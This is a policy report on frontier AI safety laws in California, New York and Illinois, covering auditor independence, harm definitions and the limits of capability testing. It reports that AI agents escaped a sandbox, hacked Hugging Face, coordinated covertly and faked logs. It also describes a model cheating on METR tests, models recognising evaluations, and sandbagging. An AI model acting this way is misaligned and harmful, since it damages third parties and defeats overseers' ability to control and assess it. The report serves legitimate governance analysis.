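*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (2026) on carrying out laws like SB 53, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Kwon and Casper found no provision in SB 53 for checking whether companies' summaries were accurate. The state began adding this verification in autumn 2026.

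Newsom signed two laws in September. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying *independent verification organizations*, expert bodies that can review models and systems for safety risks and recommend changes. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether models and systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law seems to require developers to hire these organizations or auditors, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) later presented mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal.

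On September 18, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up both laws and gave a group of experts two months to recommend further changes. According to Random Lengths News, he asked them to consider requiring companies to host a verification organization in their laboratories for regular audits and to have outsiders verify their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Companies might also have to maintain an emergency shutoff that a verification organization would test continually. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

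The report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* was the basis for the recommendations Newsom presented in Washington on November 18. It proposes that the state write baseline standards and that independent organizations test compliance during training, development and deployment. The organizations would turn the standards into test procedures, keep assessing the models and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report.

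These proposals would fill many of the gaps Kwon and Casper found. Testing would begin before release, and officials would see an outside tester's full findings instead of the company's summary. Alder's new tools would probably be assessed whether or not the developer called them a substantial modification. But the legislature would still have to decide how often testers return, what they examine and which companies are covered. The governor's office wrote that "all AI companies" must follow the standards, while Anadolu's account refers to major developers of advanced models. The difference matters because continuous testing is reasonable to require of five or ten companies but unworkable for several thousand.

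The report also addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the practice. These rules resemble Kwon and Casper's idea of a duty that depends on the work a system does, and they would apply even to models used only inside the company.

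Other recommendations cover what happens when testing fails. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's deadline, now the longest of the three states, would become the shortest, since New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

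Officials could also order a model shut down. Anadolu reports that they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. An order could not recall weights that people have already downloaded. Developers would have to show in advance that they can shut a model down, which would test the system around the model.

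None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". In the remark that Jefferson Public Radio quoted, he did not mention testing at every stage, which would cost companies the most from day to day.

### Who chooses the auditor?

An outside test is worth less if the company picks the tester and can decline to hire it again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to keep getting work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select.

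ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire the internal access that each evaluation needs, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with engineers. METR will run two assessments centered on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

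This is far more access than SB 53 gives the state of California, and it includes models that OpenAI has not released. But OpenAI recruited the evaluators itself, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish its findings.

The White House accord of September, which the company cited as one reason for the agreements, is also voluntary. Its six signatories have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by January 31, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet.)

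The California experts want the state to license auditors and to revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or skill. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. This would address the pressure Saurous described, because an auditor with harsh findings would not lose its next job. Licensing alone would not, since a company could still choose the most lenient licensed firm. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding, so that companies would not control auditors' pay.

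Under the September order's idea, auditors would work inside the laboratories every day. They would notice Alder's new tools when the engineers first tried them, but they would also come to know the people they are judging. Assigning auditors for a fixed term would limit this familiarity. The experts' plan also has a conflict of interest. It would fund CalCompute, the state's public computing project, through a surcharge on audit fees, so the state would gain a little whenever audits became more expensive.

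The harder constraint may be the number of qualified people. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California office that receives the companies' filings. Barring anyone with recent ties to a laboratory would protect independence, but it could exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, including those at the four organizations OpenAI has just engaged. Illinois will need auditors for every large frontier developer by 2028.

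## What do the harm definitions in state laws set off?

The state laws on frontier models refer mostly to harm that has not happened yet. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must manage the risk of a catastrophe, so it has to forecast what its model could do. Harm that has already happened sets off a lighter duty to send the state a report. Past harm seems a simpler basis for a rule than training compute or test scores, because a regulator doesn't need to test a model to tell that an AI agent has broken into another company's servers.

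Suppose a developer is about to release a model with extensive knowledge of toxins. If the developer can foresee that the model might help someone poison a city's water supply, its published framework must explain how it assesses and reduces that risk. If the model is later used at a hospital, escapes its operators' control and kills a patient by switching off a ventilator, the developer must report the death, although one death falls far short of a catastrophe.

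### Fifty people or $1 billion

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "catastrophic risk" must be foreseeable and material. It is a risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

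- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Even very large harm doesn't count unless it meets every part of this definition. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug to 300 patients at different clinics, the harm comes from many incidents and involves none of the listed conduct. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid and 60 people die, the clause on cyberattacks doesn't cover it because the gang supervised the model. The drafters seem to have had an autonomous attacker in mind, but a human attacker using a capable model is at least as easy to foresee.

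The act also does not define "single incident." If an agent broke into 60 banks in one night and took $20 million from each, it would have stolen $1.2 billion, and a lawyer could describe the thefts as one incident or as 60.

Several exclusions narrow the definition further. One covers information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad kind of model behind most chatbots. A model that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook therefore doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. A model that turns 40 scattered papers into a working recipe probably does, because the recipe doesn't exist elsewhere in similar form. A developer also can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's foundation model gives the same help. Meta could make that argument under its own policy, which requires that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

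The act also excludes lawful federal government activity and any fall in share value. If an AI attack destroyed $400 million of equipment and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $400 million would count.

### Models combined with other software

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Almost every deployed system combines a model with other software, so if this exclusion were read broadly, the definition would cover very little harm.

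The wording doesn't support that reading. A system that attacks a water company might use a frontier model to choose targets and write commands, and an ordinary network scanner to look for weak points. The scanner is other software, but the model still contributed materially, so the risk counts. The exclusion applies if a gang uses the model only to translate its ransom notes while conventional malware locks the victims' files.

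The exclusion changes little in either example, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It matters more in cases between them, since the act does not define "materially". An integrator might build a break-in tool from a frontier model that plans, a smaller model below the compute threshold that writes the attack code, and scaffolding that retries each step 500 times. If a weaker planner would do almost as well, the frontier developer can argue that its model did not materially contribute. Settling the argument would require a capability evaluation that compares the tool with and without the frontier model.

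The developer has to make this judgment before any harm occurs, when it decides which risks to assess, and it may not know what its customers will build. The integrator knows what it is building, but SB 53 doesn't cover integrators.

### What a developer must report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." These include harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control of a frontier model that kills or injures someone, and unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

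If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the developer has nothing to report under SB 53 until the theft leads to harm. An earlier version of the bill was broader. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that three of the four kinds require an injury or death. That is nearly right, but a catastrophic risk can also come about through property damage alone.

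The clause on loss of control requires the least harm, since one injury is enough, but the act doesn't define loss of control. In the earlier example, the hospital's network agent crashed the drug-records server with a command its password allowed it to run. The agent did not escape anyone's control, so if a patient died, the developer could reasonably conclude that the death wasn't reportable. If the agent had stolen the password, the death would probably be reportable, provided the developer heard about it. The hospital or the patient's family could also tell the state, since the public can report incidents too.

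The act's penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $40 million in revenue has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under the act if it doesn't. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI, according to a press release on the California State Senate site from Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill.

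The public will not see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators an anonymized summary each year. Another state agency must annually review the definitions that determine which models and developers the act covers, but nobody has a standing duty to review the harm definitions.

### The other bills

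Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have required developers to work out whether their products could kill people on a mass scale or disable essential infrastructure. CalMatters reports that it would also have clarified developers' legal liability for harm. SB 53 kept the requirement to forecast mass harm but dropped the liability provision.

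New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, set the threshold for critical harm at 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and would have barred developers from releasing models they found to pose an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It would also have required developers to report events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (quoted in Willkie, 2025), so a near miss could have qualified. The 2026 amendment replaced the article containing these provisions with one based on California's terms.

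Illinois also copied California's definitions closely, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but both states set shorter deadlines.

| Law | Harm to foresee | Events to report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | Critical harm, or evidence of an increased risk of it | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
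| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Mostly harm that has happened, plus some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
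| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's penalty figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can pass them to the attorney general. The act gives private parties no right to sue, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

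The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, in a version from before the governor signed it) starts the 72 hours when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer finds signs in its logs on March 1 that its agent caused a fatal outage, and confirms it on March 11. Under the Illinois wording, the report is due on March 4. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on March 11 and report it on March 26. The Illinois wording therefore gives a developer less reason to investigate slowly.

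Another Illinois Senate bill, SB 3312, provided for incident reports, civil penalties and a state review of the definitions. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* page, and SB 315 became law instead.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The breach of July 2026 began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and had put the models in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, based on OpenAI's account, that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service, reached a machine with internet access and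 broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. They had reasoned that the platform might hold the answers to the test.

About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents used to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared connected with hacking tests.

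OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach voluntarily. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reports.

He was clearly right about most of the definition. The agents carried out an autonomous cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and both are on the list of catastrophic conduct. But no injury was reported, and access to five datasets is far short of $1 billion in damage. Wiener's press release had listed "major cyber-attacks" among the incidents that companies would have to report, but under the enacted text an attack qualifies only if it causes severe harm.

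The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation. The statutory exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's article nonetheless treats the breach as exempt because it happened during a safety evaluation.

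OpenAI's better defense would be that the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Faked logs in a hacking test might demonstrate such a risk, or might show only that the test environment was badly built. Snow testified roughly two weeks before METR published its findings, so his office may not have considered the logs. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

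Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and those didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Because the threshold is so high, the state learns little from an absence of reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so a company that an agent breaks into can face a stricter reporting duty than the company running the agent.

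Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He was defending his own bill, but he has a reasonable case on prevention, because the bill required annual outside audits from January 2026 whether or not anything had gone wrong. An auditor might have noticed the weak sandbox before July. New York's original wording, which the state had repealed four months earlier, would probably have covered a breach like this too, since 700 agents breaking into another company is good evidence of increased risk.

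### What OpenAI asked for

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

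This would remove the requirement for casualties, so an agent that could get into a hospital's files would count whether or not it hurt a patient. But the request, as OpenAI worded it, was for a duty to watch for such conduct, not a duty to report it to the state. Newsom went further in his September order, asking agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and in November his expert panel proposed wider and faster reporting.

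Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Fortune that new monitoring rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find them harder to afford. OpenAI had similarly warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often can't bear compliance costs meant for large ones. Kimura's concern has some force, because OpenAI already has to pay for much of this monitoring after its own breach. But he accepted that the protections might be necessary, and a company that lets agents practice breaking into computers does need to monitor them, however small it is.

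### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit has two legal grounds, neither of them an AI law: public nuisance, which covers conditions that endanger the community at large, and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices.

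SB 53 does not rule out a suit like this, since its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A company can still face a suit over a breach that does not qualify as a critical safety incident.

Bonta's office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators there had been more than 80, though these were not necessarily successful attacks. It also alleges that on September 20, OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours.

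OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, and fine each of two defendants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could instead count misleading statements, for example. The order and the loss of profits would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

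General law can also cover harms that the frontier laws leave out. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. These harms happen to people one at a time, so SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes them even if the total is large. In the Hugging Face case, Bonta is using nuisance law against a continuing danger, so he doesn't need to show a billion dollars in damage. It is uncertain whether a judge will accept an AI developer's testing practices as a public nuisance, and the company will find out only after it has acted.

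### Does a harm trigger act too late?

Newsom wrote in his 2024 veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. The objection to waiting for harm is strongest for weapons. A report filed 72 hours after someone releases a pathogen does little for the people already exposed, though it may help protect others.

Liability can work earlier than reporting, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But someone has to trace the damage to the company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED. If the agents had run on a downloaded model in an unknown location, there might have been nobody to sue. Liability also has a limit, because no company could pay for 100,000 deaths, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, larger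 ones give it no further reason to be careful.

A law that acts on harm doesn't require anyone to predict which models will be dangerous. After the July breach, investigators worked from records of what the agents had done, and the models' training compute and benchmark scores were irrelevant. The same approach would cover Wren, the hypothetical distilled model that California's compute threshold misses. SB 53 gives up this advantage by requiring incident reports only for frontier models. It encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their other models, but if Wren killed someone, the act would not require its developer to report the death to the state.

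Legislators could make the laws apply sooner by covering near misses, as New York's first version did. The developer would then have to judge whether an event shows an increased risk of catastrophe, which again requires a forecast. A simpler trigger would be a small harm that investigators can verify from logs, such as an agent entering another organization's computers without permission. It requires no casualties or prediction, and it would have covered the July breach. Even if all of the 80 or more losses of control alleged at OpenAI had qualified, a small state office could have read the reports.

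## How hard is it to measure capability for legal purposes?

An agent's logs can show that it broke into another organization's computers, but a capability trigger has to work before anything like that happens. A company that wants to avoid the duties has to prove that its system cannot do something dangerous. Suppose a legislature wrote such a rule for systems like Alder, the hypothetical chat assistant whose developer later let it use the internet and work unattended. The developer could sell Alder without restrictions only after certifying that it completes a realistic attack on a computer network in fewer than half of its attempts.

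Testers would have to choose the tasks, get the best performance they can out of Alder, run enough attempts, score them, compare the results with what people can do, and decide what an unclear result means. Almost any of these choices could change which side of the legal threshold Alder falls on.

### Choosing the tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on small hacking tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours.

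Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks on every attempt, so testers know it can handle 12 hours of expert work but don't know its limit. If a statute set its threshold at 40 hours, these tasks could not show that Mythos Preview was below it.

AISI also builds harder tests called *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must attack in many connected steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended company. Alder's developer could reasonably object that this isn't the "realistic" attack the statute requires.

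A failed test can be just as hard to interpret. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the equipment. A newer version of the model soon finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

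### When the test itself is wrong

Some benchmark tasks are broken. SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, tests models on changes taken from the history of real software projects, using hidden tests to check their code. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty.

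An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

The faults both raise and lower scores. Some hidden tests reject correct code because it doesn't match a detail missing from the instructions, while others accept half-finished fixes. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have gained at least ten points from broken ones. It might have benefited from loose tests, guessed the unstated details, or seen the answers before. The ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according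 to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI has an interest in how people judge coding tests, but an outsider's review, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reached a similar conclusion. It covered the whole set and found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, not counting tests that are too easy to pass.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. A legislature that wrote SWE-bench Pro into a statute that month would have needed to amend the statute by July. This is a good reason to leave the choice of tests to an agency that can change them quickly.

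### Getting the best performance

Testers usually cap the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that a model may use on a task. AISI caps its small hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that this understates what they can do. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap to 50 million increased its estimate of the longest tasks that the leading models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14. If a law set its threshold at eight hours, whether these models crossed it would depend on which cap the testers used.

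The token cap matters most for long tasks. AISI found that a task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. An agent with a low cap therefore runs out of tokens first on the longest tasks, which are often the ones a rule about serious attacks would depend on. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. The cap matters less on some other tests, such as the medical benchmark HealthBench, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

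The software around the model, which testers call a *harness*, can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract puzzle games without instructions, so a high score on it isn't dangerous in itself. In September 2026, the foundation that runs it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, and the lower one about $26,000.

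Testers can also set how much a model reasons before it acts. Depending on this setting, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and at least 96.7% with the other harness. Astra would have fallen below a legal threshold of 80% with the standard harness and above it with the other.

ARC Prize will publish both kinds of result. It uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies because it tests them all under the same conditions. A rule about danger would instead need the stronger setup. But a developer that certifies its own model has an incentive to use a weaker setup, which is less work and more likely to keep the model below the threshold.

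### Three successes in ten

In April 2026, AISI gave Mythos Preview 10 attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step cyberattack test, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed an average of 22 steps and was the first to finish the whole attack, which it did in three attempts.

A score of three in ten does not establish that a model falls below a 50% line, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would still get three or fewer successes in about 17% of ten-attempt tests. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, it would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from about 11% to 60% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

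The true rate could be 11% or 60%, so a developer required to prove that its model is below 50% would fail, and so would a regulator required to prove that it is above 50%. The burden of proof would therefore decide the case, and if a statute set the line without assigning the burden, a court would have to assign it.

More attempts narrow the range of plausible success rates. With 9 successes in 30 attempts, the range would be 17% to 48%, just low enough to certify the model as below the line. If the line were at 40%, a developer whose model kept succeeding 30% of the time would need about 100 attempts to certify it.

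A 50% success threshold is also a strange choice for a serious attack, because an attacker can keep retrying. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 82% chance of failing all 10 attempts in a test like AISI's. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 2%, testers would need to see 149 failures in a row.

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for its success rate is 31% to 83%, which overlaps the earlier version's interval. Given nine successes in 20 attempts across both versions, a gap this large in the newer one's favor would appear about 18% of the time even if the two were equally able. AISI had other reasons to think the newer version was stronger, including its success on Cooling Tower. A regulator with only these two results on The Last Ones could not tell whether the model had improved.

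All of these intervals describe success on one simulated network. Running the same test 1,000 times would measure success on that network very precisely but provide little evidence about any other.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of agent software. In some tasks, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would face. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

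METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law set its threshold at 100 hours, METR's usual method would put the model safely below it, while counting cheating as success would put it above. Excluding the cheating attempts would not show which side the model is on, because the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because the model cheated on several of the longest tasks, and excluding those attempts left no data for them.

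The usual method of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring honest software work, but it could mislead a regulator who is worried about hacking. A model that breaks into the testing software to find the answers has shown some of the skill that the regulator wants to measure.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It also judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. An experienced evaluator can reach a sensible view without a reliable number. A regulator could too, but it would then be applying its own judgment, and a numerical threshold in the statute would have little effect on the decision.

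### Models that recognize tests

GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about being in a test environment, which is common among recent models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were from tests. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best within each of the three companies' model families compared.

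The study asked models directly about finished records, so it shows what they can notice but not what they would do about it. A model that notices a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and a dangerous ability would then go unmeasured.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model behaved more covertly when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less covertly when they added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of openly available reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. Neither result shows that a model has hidden a dangerous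 ability from its testers.

Evaluators already treat models' ability to recognize tests as a serious problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, because the model seemed to recognize the test. The paper also describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This remedy requires access to the model's internals, which an outside tester often doesn't have.

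Tests are better evidence that a model is above a capability threshold than that it is below one. A model can't easily fake a successful attack unless it cheats. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the cause could also be a low token cap, weak scaffolding, a broken task or deliberate underperformance. A law that requires a company to certify that its system is below a threshold therefore depends on the weaker kind of evidence.

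### Comparing the model with people

Some capability thresholds depend on what people can do with a model's help. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons, for example, depends on whether a model could meaningfully help a novice. The most direct test is to give novices the model and see how they do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

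Four people with AI access (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on some parts of the work, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference could also have been due to chance. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

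If a law restricted any model that doubles a novice's chance of success, this trial could not have certified that the models fell below the limit, because the best estimate of the ratio is below 2 but the range extends above it. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and about 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a trial would need at least 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

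The trial also showed why regulators can't rely on written tests instead. The models had done very well on biology benchmarks, sometimes better than experts, but they frequently gave participants incorrect genetic sequences for one of the tasks. The researchers suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Regulators using benchmark scores would probably have overestimated how much these models helped beginners.

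Such trials are also slow. This one ended on August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it on February 18, 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended, and GPT-5.3-Codex came out before publication. The researchers caution that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst risk from the leading models. Waiting for such a trial before every release would hold models back for most of a year, but a regulator that didn't wait would have to judge new models using evidence on old ones.

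### What testing costs

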